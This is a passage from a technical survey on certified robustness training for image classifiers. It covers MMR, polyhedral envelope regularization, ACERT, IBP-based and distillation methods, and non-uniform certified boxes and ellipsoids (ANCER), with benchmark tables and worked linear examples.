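The MMR experiments used handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The main comparison was with KW, Wong and Kolter's 2018 method, which computes linear bounds on the logits within a fixed radius and minimizes the worst-case loss those bounds allow. Each cell below gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy, for a small convolutional network and l-infinity perturbations.

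| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | KW | MMR | MMR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 99.2% / 0% | 98.7% / 95.6% | 98.4% / 94.0% | 98.8% / 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 88.5% / 27.0% | 78.3% / 67.6% | 85.5% / 66.4% | 85.5% / 69.3% |
| Traffic signs, 4/255 | 93.2% / 19.0% | 84.4% / 63.4% | 86.7% / 50.4% | 85.1% / 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.0% / 11.5% | 61.1% / 52.0% | 65.4% / 39.0% | 64.6% / 45.8% |

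MMR needed adversarial training to match KW. The combination was clearly better on Fashion-MNIST, where its accuracy was seven points higher, but on CIFAR-10 it certified six points less than KW. Croce and colleagues computed these figures on 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two points mean little.

The certified accuracies in the table come from KW's linear bounds and an exact solver, because these certify more than the two distances do. MMR also makes exact solving easier, because moving the faces away leaves fewer hidden units that can switch within the perturbation limit. On 1,000 handwritten digits, limited to two minutes per image, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary network and certified 1% of the images. On MMR-trained networks, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and reached a definite answer for at least 99.3%.

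Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the decision-boundary term. For a fully connected traffic-sign classifier with ten hidden layers, the average certified l2 radius was 0.12 with that term alone and 0.64 with both terms. The full penalty gave the larger certified radius in all six pairs of networks, but the upper bounds from attacks were not consistently larger for either version. Moving the linear region's faces therefore seems mainly to make robustness easier to prove.

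On fully connected networks for traffic signs, d_D gave the exact l2 robust radius for at least 94% of test images. Comparing a leading attack with these exact radii on one network showed that, for 18.5% of the test images, the attack found a perturbation at least 10% longer than the shortest one. But on convolutional networks, d_D was provably exact for fewer than 0.1% of images on every dataset tested.

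### Polyhedral envelope regularization

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, note that these polytopes are usually tiny even for robust networks, so the certificates they give are trivial in practice. They build a larger region from linear bounds on the logits. Bound propagation with linear functions, as in the first section, gives for every rival class s a vector u_s and a constant p_s such that

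z_y(x′) − z_s(x′) ≥ u_s·x′ + p_s for every x′ within ε of the input.

The points where every right-hand side is non-negative form a polyhedron with one face per rival class. No adversarial example can lie in the part of the polyhedron that is within ε of the input. The certified radius is therefore

min(ε, d), where d = min over s of max(0, (u_s·x + p_s) / ‖u_s‖).

Hidden units may switch states inside this region, since the linear bounds allow for both. Unlike MMR, the method also works with smooth units such as sigmoid and tanh.

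The formula can still certify a smaller radius when the usual test at ε fails. Take a network whose margin at the input is the same as in the linear example, but with a few hidden units that can switch nearby. Suppose the linear bound lies 2ε below x₁ + 9x₂ + b. At ε = 0.3, the bound is 1.2 at the input and 1.2 − 3 = −1.8 at the worst corner, so the usual test certifies nothing. The formula certifies a radius of 1.2/10 = 0.12, the distance from the input to the face of the polyhedron.

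At ε = 0.1, the face is 0.16 away but the bound is valid only up to 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1. The best choice is ε = 0.15, where the two limits coincide. In a plain binary search for this value, the failure at 0.3 shows only that the answer is smaller. The distance to the face also shows that the answer is at least 0.12, which shortens the search. Liu and colleagues report that this cuts running time by about 25% for fully connected networks and 10% for convolutional ones. On their CIFAR-10 networks, 10% to 20% of test images failed the usual test at 2/255 but still received a non-zero radius.

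Polyhedral envelope regularization (PER) turns the distances to the faces into a penalty,

γ · Σ max(0, 1 − d_s/α),

where d_s is the signed distance to the face for rival class s, γ sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum covers the few nearest faces. The threshold α is 1.5 times the target radius. Liu and colleagues also combine PER with adversarial training by measuring the distances from an adversarial example instead of the original image. They leave the penalty out early in training, when the polyhedron is not yet meaningful, and compute it for only part of each batch to save memory.

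On the CIFAR-10 network and radius from the table above, PER with adversarial training had 73.3% accuracy and 52.1% certified accuracy. KW certified almost the same share, 52.0%, but its accuracy was about 61%. On handwritten digits at radius 0.1, the same version of PER had 99.5% accuracy and 98.5% certified accuracy, compared with 98.8% and 95.6% for KW. These figures use the looser of two methods for computing the linear bounds, which needs less computation. The tighter method gave similar results.

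Liu and colleagues attribute PER's higher accuracy to its hinge. KW keeps rewarding inputs that are already certified well beyond the target, and its CIFAR-10 network had many of them, while PER's radii clustered just above the target. Replacing the cross-entropy in KW with a hinge did not help, because a hinge on logits needs one threshold for inputs whose logits differ in scale. A hinge on distances, as in CRM, avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues report that their network had the largest weights and take this as a sign that PER restricts the network less. This is weak evidence, because scaling up the last layer enlarges the weights without changing the classifier.

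PER works best at small radii. CROWN-IBP, by comparison, trains at a fixed radius and combines intervals in the hidden layers with linear bounds at the output. On a larger network for handwritten digits, the version of PER with tighter bounds certified 96.5% of images at radius 0.1, compared with 96.1% for CROWN-IBP. At radius 0.4, PER certified 79.9% and CROWN-IBP 81.4%. More hidden units can switch on or off within a larger radius, so the linear bounds become looser and the loss becomes harder to minimize.

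### Adaptive certified training

PER still needs an ε at which to compute its bounds. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, a workshop paper, instead train on each input at its own certified radius. Their method, ACERT, uses interval bound propagation. Let M(ε) be the lower bound of the true logit minus the highest upper bound of any other logit when the input box has half-width ε. A larger box contains every smaller one, so M can only fall as ε grows, and the certified radius r is the point where

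M(r) = 0.

If M is still positive at a preset cap ε_max, the radius is ε_max.

A standard root-finding routine locates r, usually in two to four steps. To see how r depends on the weights θ, differentiate M(r) = 0:

∂r/∂θ = (∂M/∂θ) / (−∂M/∂ε), with both derivatives taken at ε = r.

The denominator is positive, so a small change to the weights that raises M at the current radius also enlarges the radius. ACERT therefore minimizes the cross-entropy of the worst-case logits at ε = r.

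The value of this loss is a poor measure of the region's size. At ε = r the worst-case logit of the true class equals that of its strongest rival, so with two classes the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whether r is 0.01 or 0.1. The gradient is useful only because training holds r constant while computing it. The weight on the radius, as discussed in the third section, is then half of −∂M/∂ε, which is 5 in the linear example, where M falls by 10 for each unit of radius. ACERT thus gives more weight to inputs whose certified margin falls steeply with distance.

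The full loss is κ times the ordinary cross-entropy plus (1 − κ) times the robust loss. Varying κ produces a range of networks, from accurate to robust. To choose among them, Nurlanov and colleagues propose the accuracy-robustness trade-off score (ART),

ART = √(accuracy × ACR/ε_max),

where ACR is the average certified radius.

| Dataset and cap | Method | κ | Accuracy | ACR as a share of the cap | ART |
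|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8.8/255 | FastIBP | 0 | 48.9% | 41.2% | 44.9 |
| | FastIBP | 0.8 | 62.8% | 40.7% | 50.5 |
| | SABR | 0 | 52.4% | 42.5% | 47.1 |
| | ACERT | 0 | 62.2% | 41.8% | 51.0 |
| | ACERT | 0.25 | 64.6% | 41.2% | 51.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | FastIBP | 0 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 23.0 |
| | FastIBP | 0.85 | 30.7% | 19.9% | 24.6 |
| | SABR | 0 | 28.9% | 20.0% | 24.0 |
| | ACERT | 0 | 32.7% | 21.4% | 26.3 |

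FastIBP is an improved form of fixed-radius IBP training. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole region. On CIFAR-10, either adapting the radius or adding the ordinary loss raises ART from 45 to about 51, and doing both adds less than a point. ACERT's advantage is larger for networks with high accuracy. At 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its average radius was 18% of the cap, twice that of FastIBP. On handwritten digits with a cap of 0.4, ACERT scored 96.7 and FastIBP scored 96.1.

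SABR had the largest average radius on CIFAR-10, even though the comparison by Nurlanov and colleagues put it at a disadvantage. They certified every network with plain intervals, whereas the SABR paper used a more precise verifier. They also tuned κ for FastIBP and ACERT but used SABR's published networks unchanged.

ART gives accuracy extra influence because misclassified inputs already count as zero in the ACR. The score equals the accuracy multiplied by the square root of the average radius among correctly classified inputs, with that radius expressed as a share of the cap. A one-percent relative gain in accuracy therefore raises ART twice as much as the same relative gain in that radius. Nurlanov and colleagues point out that rescaling the radii does not change the ranking of methods. A different cap can change it, however, because the cap also cuts off large radii.

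ACERT takes about 3.3 times as long per step as FastIBP. Both methods benefit from a warm-up at the start of training, in which ACERT gradually raises its cap and FastIBP gradually raises its radius. Without the warm-up, ART on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.6 points for ACERT and 13.5 for FastIBP at κ = 0. All features of an input still share the same radius. The non-uniform boxes in the next section remove this restriction.

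### Why most certified training fixes the radius

Most certified training chooses ε in advance and tries to minimize the worst-case loss inside that radius,

max over x′ within ε of the input of cross-entropy(x′).

One reason to fix ε is that the field's main measure is certified accuracy at a stated perturbation limit, so certifying a radius beyond that limit doesn't improve the result. Fixing ε also avoids a search in every training step. The worst-case loss is hard to compute exactly but easy to bound, since an adversarial example gives a lower bound and IBP gives an upper bound.

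In the linear example, the worst-case margin at radius ε is 1.8 − 10ε. It is 0.8 at ε = 0.1, which passes the test, and −1.2 at ε = 0.3, which fails. A small change to the weights alters neither result. The certified radius is 0.18 regardless of which ε is tested, so an objective that rewards it has a gradient whichever ε the designer chose.

Fixed-radius training with cross-entropy does have a gradient at both values, since the loss is 0.371 at ε = 0.1 and 1.463 at ε = 0.3. But this gradient may not point towards a larger region. Consider two possible training steps:

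| Step | Margin | Sum of absolute weights | Certified radius | Worst-case margin at 0.1 | Worst-case margin at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.80 | 10 | 0.180 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| A | 1.95 | 11 | 0.177 | 0.85 | −1.35 |
| B | 1.60 | 9 | 0.178 | 0.70 | −1.10 |

Both steps shrink the region, but training at ε = 0.1 rewards step A and training at ε = 0.3 rewards step B. Reducing the sum of the weights by one improves the training objective as much as raising the margin by ε, so a small ε favours a large margin and a large ε favours small weights. This trade-off matches the one that determines the size of the region only when ε equals the input's own radius (0.18 here), which is the ε that ACERT uses.

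If only perturbations of up to 0.1 matter, step A is an improvement despite the smaller region, because perturbations within that limit are now further from changing the prediction. If the network cannot be made robust for some inputs at the larger ε of 0.3, training keeps shrinking its weights because of those inputs, which can reduce accuracy on the rest.

### Fixed-radius training in 2025 and 2026

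The strongest fixed-radius methods for ReLU networks combine the two bounds on the worst-case loss. MTL-IBP, from 2024, uses the simplest combination:

loss = (1 − α) · loss at an adversarial example + α · IBP loss.

In the linear example at ε = 0.1, the adversarial loss is the exact 0.371. If IBP bounds the two logits separately, the worst-case margin is 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 and the IBP loss is 0.513. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.385. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) calls losses that move continuously between the two bounds in this way "expressive". These losses may underestimate the worst case, so a separate verifier has to certify the finished network. The verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases according to which hidden units are on and computes bounds for each case.

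Adversarial training alone is not enough to ensure that a verifier can certify a network's robustness. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used it to train a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks of size 2/255 on 72.4% of test images, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Mao and colleagues retrained the leading methods with the same network, verifier and tuning procedure. Almost all improved on their published results, but the older ones often improved more. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP's certified accuracy rose from the published 35.0% to 35.3%, while MTL-IBP's stayed at 35.4%. At 2/255, a large gap remained between IBP at 56.0% and MTL-IBP at 64.4%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), discussed in a later section, revisits how the field makes such comparisons.

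Two methods from 2026 add adversarial distillation. They first train a teacher network adversarially. The teacher is accurate and withstands attacks but is hard to certify. They then train a student network with the same architecture to imitate the teacher on perturbed inputs, while an IBP term keeps the student certifiable.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, penalizes the squared distance between the teacher's features (the activations just before the last layer) on the clean image and the student's features on perturbed images. Because the worst perturbation is too hard to find, the penalty combines the distance at an adversarial example with an upper bound that IBP computes. For each feature, the upper bound uses whichever end of the student's interval is further from the teacher's value.

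AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares output probabilities instead. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · IBP loss,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and x_adv is an adversarial example for the student. Melis and colleagues prove that the first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. It therefore has a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the best difference between the student's logits is log 8, about 2.08. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the loss.

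The following table gives the accuracy and certified accuracy figures that Melis and colleagues collected. The IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP figures come from networks that Mao and colleagues retrained.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
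| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in all three columns, but it leads CC-Dist by at most half a point, which is about one standard error on 10,000 test images. CC-Dist has the higher accuracy, by almost four points on Tiny-ImageNet. When Melis and colleagues retrained both methods with the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings, CC-Dist's certified accuracy at 2/255 fell to 59.8%, while AD-CERT reached 65.2%. They acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow this gap.

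The IBP term needs only a small weight. On Tiny-ImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied this weight, α, between 0.0005 and 0.05. Accuracy rose steadily as α decreased. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but below a certain point the network became very hard to certify.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow at the larger radius of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of test images with IBP in 2018, and the best ReLU network in the table certifies 35.8%. The AD-CERT student is 20 points less accurate than its teacher at this radius, compared with 9 points at 2/255.

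### Whether size-based objectives compete

MMR and PER performed comparably to the fixed-radius methods of 2018 and 2019, but neither Mao and colleagues nor Melis and colleagues include MMR, PER or ACERT in their comparisons. The published figures are not enough to rank these three against the recent methods. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, PER's 52.1% is 13 points below AD-CERT, but PER used a network with two convolutional layers, while the recent methods use one with seven layers in total. ACERT used the larger network, but Nurlanov and colleagues report its average radius and not its certified accuracy at 8/255.

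In one clear case, a size-based objective outperformed the fixed-radius ReLU methods. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the l-infinity-distance networks of the third section, trained with a clipped hinge, had certified accuracy about four points higher than AD-CERT. Most of this advantage may come from the architecture. SortNet, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction, has a similar result at 8/255, but it certifies far fewer images than AD-CERT at 2/255 and on Tiny-ImageNet.

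## How is the certified region of largest volume found?

A box can have a separate half-width for each feature, unlike the regions that ACERT uses, so its volume can be much larger. Liu and colleagues search for such boxes in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, and Eiras and colleagues search for ellipsoids with ANCER. Both methods choose a region for a network whose weights are already fixed, but the quantity they maximize could also serve as a training objective.

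### Minimizing the negative log-volume

For an input with true class y, Liu and colleagues look for the half-widths that

minimize −(log ε₁ + log ε₂ + ⋯ + log εₙ)

subject to z_y − z_s ≥ δ everywhere in the box, for every rival class s.

The small positive constant δ keeps the true logit strictly larger than the others. If all the half-widths had to be equal, a binary search could find their single value. A digit image has 784 unknown half-widths, so the method uses gradients to choose a search direction.

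The logarithm turns the product of the half-widths into a sum, which keeps the value within the range a computer can store. If 784 half-widths have a geometric mean of 0.0349, their product is about 10⁻¹¹⁴², far below the smallest positive number in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, but the sum of their natural logarithms is about −2,630.

The logarithm also makes the objective convex. Maximizing the product directly is a less well-behaved problem because the product is not concave. For example, the square with half-widths (0.4, 0.4) lies midway between those with half-widths (0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6). Its product is 0.16, but a concave function would give at least 0.20, the average of the other two products. The term −log ε_j also acts as a log barrier. It goes to infinity as ε_j approaches zero, so no half-width can be zero at the optimum.

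The problem can still be non-convex when the objective is convex, because the set of boxes that satisfy the constraint may not be convex. For example, a few ReLU units can compute the margin 0.2 − min(x₁, x₂). The network then predicts the rival class only where both features exceed 0.2, so a box centered on an input at the origin is safe if either half-width is below 0.2. Boxes with half-widths just below (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) are safe, but the box midway between them, near (0.4, 0.55), is not. If the features can move by at most 0.6 and 0.9, a gradient search may stop near the first box even though the second has 1.5 times the area.

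### The best box for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the constraint is convex and the largest box has a simple formula. Let m be the margin at the input and w_j the weight of feature j in the margin. The worst corner of the box lowers the margin by the sum of |w_j|·ε_j, so the box is certified only if this sum is at most m.

Widening any half-width by 1% adds the same amount to the log-volume. The cost in margin is 1% of |w_j|·ε_j, which differs between features unless these products are equal. If they differ, narrowing the box along an expensive feature and widening it along a cheap one increases the volume. In the best box, every feature therefore uses the same share of the margin, and

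ε_j = m / (n·|w_j|).

In the running example, m is 1.8 and the weights are 1 and 9, so the half-widths are 1.8/2 = 0.9 and 1.8/18 = 0.1. These are the half-widths of the long box from the second section, and their geometric mean is 0.3, compared with 0.18 for the square.

The box is narrower than the square along the sensitive second feature, at 0.1 instead of 0.18. In n dimensions, the best box's smallest half-width can be up to n times smaller than the uniform half-width. The difference approaches a factor of n when one weight is much larger than all the others combined.

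The formula also divides by zero if a feature's weight is zero. The box can then extend without limit along that feature, so its volume is infinite and the problem has no solution. A very small weight also makes the box too wide. If the first weight were 0.001 instead of 1, the first half-width would be 900, which is more than any pixel can change. This happens because the optimization problem of Liu and colleagues doesn't limit the input range.

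Capping the half-widths fixes this. If the first feature in the example can move by at most 0.5, it uses only 0.5 of the margin. The remaining 1.3 goes to the second, more sensitive feature, whose half-width grows to about 0.144 (1.3/9).

The ratio between the best box and the uniform box has a simple interpretation. The uniform half-width is m divided by n times the arithmetic mean of the absolute weights, and the geometric mean of the best box is m divided by n times their geometric mean. The ratio is therefore

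arithmetic mean of |w_j| / geometric mean of |w_j|,

which is 5/3, or 1.67, in the example. It equals 1 when all the features matter equally and grows as the weights become more uneven.

### A constraint that a computer can check

For a neural network, nobody can compute the lowest margin in a box exactly at reasonable cost. Liu and colleagues replace the constraint with a stricter one from bound propagation:

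lower bound of the true logit − upper bound of each rival logit ≥ δ.

Some safe boxes fail this test, so the method can miss the largest one, and the volume it finds is a lower bound on the largest possible volume.

The method computes each neuron's bounds with plain intervals and with pairs of parallel lines, then keeps the tighter result. Neither technique is always tighter. Suppose two features can each move by up to ε, and a ReLU unit receives their difference, which is zero at the input. The unit's output lies between 0 and 2ε. Intervals give exactly this range, but parallel lines give −ε to 2ε. Now add a second unit that receives the opposite difference, and sum the two outputs. The true range is still 0 to 2ε, because only one unit can be on at a time. The lines now give the exact range, while intervals give 0 to 4ε.

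Both techniques yield bounds that are differentiable almost everywhere in the half-widths, so backpropagation can find how each half-width affects the constraint.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Liu and colleagues solve the relaxed problem with the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into penalty terms. With one rival class, let v be the left side of the test above minus δ. A box passes if v is at least zero. The method writes this condition as v = s, where the slack s cannot be negative, and minimizes

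−Σ log ε_j + λ·(v − s) + (ρ/2)·(v − s)².

The number λ is a multiplier that starts at zero, and ρ is a positive constant. For any box, the best slack is s = max(0, v + λ/ρ), so only the half-widths remain to be optimized. Each round has two steps:

1. Adjust the half-widths by gradient descent, with λ and ρ fixed.
2. Replace λ with λ + ρ·(v − s).

If the box is too large, v is negative and the second step lowers λ, which increases the penalty for the same violation in the next round. With several rival classes, each has its own multiplier. The constant ρ can increase between rounds but never decreases.

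The linear example shows how quickly this can work. With ρ = 10 and δ = 0, solving the first step exactly in each round gives:

| Round | λ at the start | ε₁ | ε₂ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9525 | 0.1058 | −0.1050 |
| 2 | −1.0499 | 0.9029 | 0.1003 | −0.0058 |
| 3 | −1.1076 | 0.9002 | 0.1000 | −0.0003 |

A plain quadratic penalty keeps λ at zero, so the solution would stay at the values in the first row unless ρ increased. Even ρ = 1,000 would give ε₁ = 0.9006, which is less accurate than the third round's value. Very large values of ρ also make gradient descent unstable, and using the multiplier makes them unnecessary.

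Gradient steps can still overshoot. At the box (1.9, 0.1), v is −1 and the gradient of the objective with respect to ε₂ is 80. A step of size 0.01 would move ε₂ from 0.1 to −0.7, where its logarithm is undefined. Liu and colleagues therefore write ε_j = ζ_j² and optimize ζ_j, which can be positive or negative. A step of the same size then moves ζ₂ from 0.316 to −0.190, so ε₂ becomes 0.036. They also limit the length of the gradient, which can become very large when a half-width is small or ρ is large.

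All three boxes in the table slightly violate the constraint, so the algorithm ends by multiplying every half-width by 0.99 until the box passes the test. In the example, one multiplication is enough and gives (0.891, 0.099). The certificate depends only on this final test, so a poor search can produce a small box but not an invalid one. Each multiplication lowers the geometric mean of the half-widths by 1%, which in 784 dimensions divides the volume by about 2,600.

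### Larger boxes after adversarial training

Liu and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks with three hidden layers. They trained each network normally and adversarially, using 20-step attacks with a limit of 0.1 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1. The table gives the average uniform half-width, the average geometric mean of the non-uniform half-widths, and their ratio.

| Dataset and neurons per layer | Training | Uniform | Non-uniform | Ratio |
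|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 100 | Normal | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.183 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.425 |
| Handwritten digits, 300 | Normal | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.133 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.769 |
| Handwritten digits, 500 | Normal | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.129 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.677 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | Normal | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.052 |
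| | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.468 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.273 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.204 |

For the first network, adversarial training raises the volume ratio from the 10⁵⁷ mentioned earlier to 2.425⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁰².

For every network, the ratio is larger after adversarial training. By the linear formula, this suggests that adversarial training makes the network's sensitivity less even across pixels. On one digit image, some half-widths of an adversarially trained network were as large as 0.4, compared with a uniform half-width of 0.0568.

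Some of the certificates in the SVHN rows cover very little. Neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 2/255, or 0.0078, apart on this scale, so a uniform half-width of 0.0022 doesn't allow a pixel to change by even one level. The average geometric mean of 0.0072 is also below one level, though individual half-widths may exceed one level.

The averages don't reveal how narrow the boxes became along the most sensitive pixels.

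### One shape for many images

The half-widths also show which pixels a network relies on. Liu and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. For the adversarially trained network, the half-widths were small near the top of the image, where a 7 has a horizontal stroke and a 1 does not, and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share. For the normally trained network, the pattern was mostly noise.

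The boxes for different images had similar shapes. On the 300-neuron digit networks, the average cosine similarity between the half-widths of two test images' boxes was 0.977 after normal training and 0.996 after adversarial training. Two random vectors with entries between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. For a linear classifier the similarity is 1, because each half-width is proportional to 1/|w_j| at every input. Adversarial training raised the average similarity on all the digit networks and on SVHN, but lowered it slightly on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.981 to 0.975.

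This similarity could shorten the search, since the shape found for one image is a good starting point for the next. The search is otherwise slow because every step recomputes all the bounds. Liu and colleagues also suggest using faster, approximate bounds for most of the search and valid bounds only at the end.

Another proposed extension is to rotate the box. For a linear classifier, a box with one face parallel to the decision boundary could extend indefinitely in every other direction, so a limit on the input range would be even more important.

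### ANCER: choosing the noise to maximize an ellipsoid

ANCER applies the same idea to randomized smoothing. It uses anisotropic noise, meaning Gaussian noise with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for each feature. If one divides each feature by its σᵢ, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies. The certified ball in the rescaled space has radius

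R = ½·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In the original units, this ball is an ellipsoid with semi-axes σᵢ·R. Eiras and colleagues prove the result with a Lipschitz argument. They also derive a similar certificate for uniform noise, where the certified region is a stretched l1 ball.

For each input, ANCER tries to

maximize R·(σ₁σ₂⋯σₙ)^(1/n), subject to min(σᵢ)·R ≥ r_iso.

The objective is to maximize the geometric mean of the semi-axes. Its logarithm is log R plus the average of log σᵢ, so this is again a log-volume objective. It differs from the box problem in that R depends on the noise. Increasing one σᵢ directly lengthens the corresponding semi-axis but may lower p_A, which shrinks all the semi-axes.

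Here r_iso is the largest l2 radius that can be certified using noise with the same σ in every direction, with σ chosen for that input. The constraint therefore ensures that the ellipsoid contains the l2 ball of radius r_iso, as the superset test requires. The box method does not guarantee this for its own region.

In the linear example, requiring the ellipsoid to contain the disc rules out any gain. Without this constraint, the best ellipsoid has semi-axes of 1.27 and 0.141, with a geometric mean of 0.424, but it doesn't contain the disc because its shorter semi-axis is less than the disc's radius of 0.199. An ellipsoid that contains the disc and is longer along either feature would cross the decision boundary, so the disc is the only solution.

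ANCER doesn't enforce the constraint exactly, because the constrained problem is hard to solve. Instead, it adds κ·min(σᵢ)·R to the objective, where κ is a positive constant, and keeps every σᵢ at least as large as the best common σ. With κ = 1, the relaxed problem gives semi-axes of about 1.08 and 0.16 in the linear example, so the ellipsoid no longer contains the disc. Eiras and colleagues accordingly describe ANCER's certificates as generally, but not always, better than the best balls.

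The search starts from the best common σ and takes 100 gradient steps, each with 100 noisy copies of the input. The usual sampling procedure then certifies the result. On ImageNet, the whole process took 147 seconds per image, compared with 110 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

### What ANCER gained

Eiras and colleagues applied ANCER to networks from three training methods. They compared it with a fixed σ and with a common σ chosen for each image. The last column gives the average geometric mean of ANCER's semi-axes, and the others give average l2 radii.

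| Network | Fixed σ | One σ per image | ANCER | ANCER, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian training | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.834 | 1.011 | 1.224 | 1.573 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.970 | 1.007 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian training | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 1.287 | 1.428 | 1.807 | 1.965 |

Each figure combines results from several noise levels, so the averages are higher than the single-level results reported in an earlier section for the same training methods.

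ANCER has the largest average radius in every row, although it mainly maximizes volume. Such a gain would be impossible with a fixed linear classifier. With a neural network, changing the noise also changes the smoothed classifier and can move its decision boundary away from the input, even though the base network stays the same.

On the MACER networks, ANCER had a higher average than a fixed σ and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 59% to 67%. But at the four larger radii in the comparison, it certified fewer images at three and the same share, 9%, at 2.5. The higher average probably comes partly from a few images with radii well above 2.5.

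With uniform noise on ImageNet, ANCER's average l1 radius was 0.730, almost the same as the 0.729 from choosing one noise level per image, but the geometric mean doubled to 1.513. Nearly all the gain here was in directions that do not limit the radius.

### Certificates that depend on the input's own noise

The results above need an extra safeguard, because the smoothing theorem assumes that the noise stays the same when the input changes. Suppose ANCER certifies an image x with noise Σ. The theorem guarantees that the classifier smoothed with Σ gives the same answer at x + δ. But if an attacker submits x + δ, ANCER searches again and may choose different noise, in which case the certificate does not cover the resulting prediction.

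Eiras and colleagues address this by storing every certified input with its prediction and region, a procedure they adapt from earlier work by Alfarra and colleagues. For each new input, the system compares its prediction with the stored ones:

- If the input lies in a stored region with a different label, the system abstains.
- If its own region overlaps a stored region with a different label, the system replaces the new region with a smaller ball that avoids the overlap.

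This prevents the system from giving two different labels inside one stored region, but the guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate because an attacker may still be able to make the system abstain. The answers also depend on the order of the inputs. If x + δ arrives before x, the memory does not yet contain the region around x, so the system may label x + δ incorrectly and store a region around it.

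The method also takes more computation, because every prediction requires a full search and certification, followed by a comparison with everything in memory. Eiras and colleagues recommend it for offline use, where speed matters less. In their experiments, they found few overlaps between the original regions and report that the order of the inputs had almost no effect. However, test images are usually far apart, and an attacker would deliberately choose inputs close to a stored one.

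Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) reject several papers, including the ANCER paper, that choose noise separately for each test input. They call the methodology invalid and the results untrustworthy. They acknowledge that Alfarra and colleagues later tried to fix the problem, but argue that the fix has practical drawbacks. Since ANCER's memory is adapted from that fix, the same criticism applies to it.

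Their main theorem shows how little the noise level can vary if the certificate is to work without a memory. The limit is tight because Gaussian noise in n dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, that length is about 27.7 at σ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.35, and about 24.9 at σ = 0.45. A base classifier could return one class at the first distance and another at the second, so votes collected at one noise level provide almost no information about votes at the other.

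Súkeník and colleagues calculate the smallest usable ratio between the noise levels at two inputs. When p_A is 0.999 and the second input has the lower noise level, this minimum is 0.908 for handwritten digits, 0.953 for CIFAR-10 and 0.994 for ImageNet. Below it, the vote at one input cannot certify the other, however close together they are. Certifying a useful distance requires ratios even closer to 1.

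They also build a valid method in which σ depends on the input's distance to the nearest training images and changes very slowly between inputs. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, this method improved on a constant σ at low noise levels but was generally worse at higher ones. They could not use it on ImageNet because of numerical problems.

This objection does not affect the ellipsoid certificate itself, which is valid without a memory if all inputs share one noise pattern. Eiras and colleagues warn that a fixed pattern could perform much worse than ordinary noise on some inputs. But the boxes of Liu and colleagues had nearly the same shape for every image, which suggests that a shared pattern could capture much of the gain. Hong and colleagues learned such a pattern for a whole dataset in 2025.

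### Training the network and the noise together

Hong and Hong come closest to training a network for a non-uniform region. They train the classifier together with a noise generator, a small convolutional network that takes an image and returns a mean and a standard deviation for the noise on each pixel. The loss has three parts:

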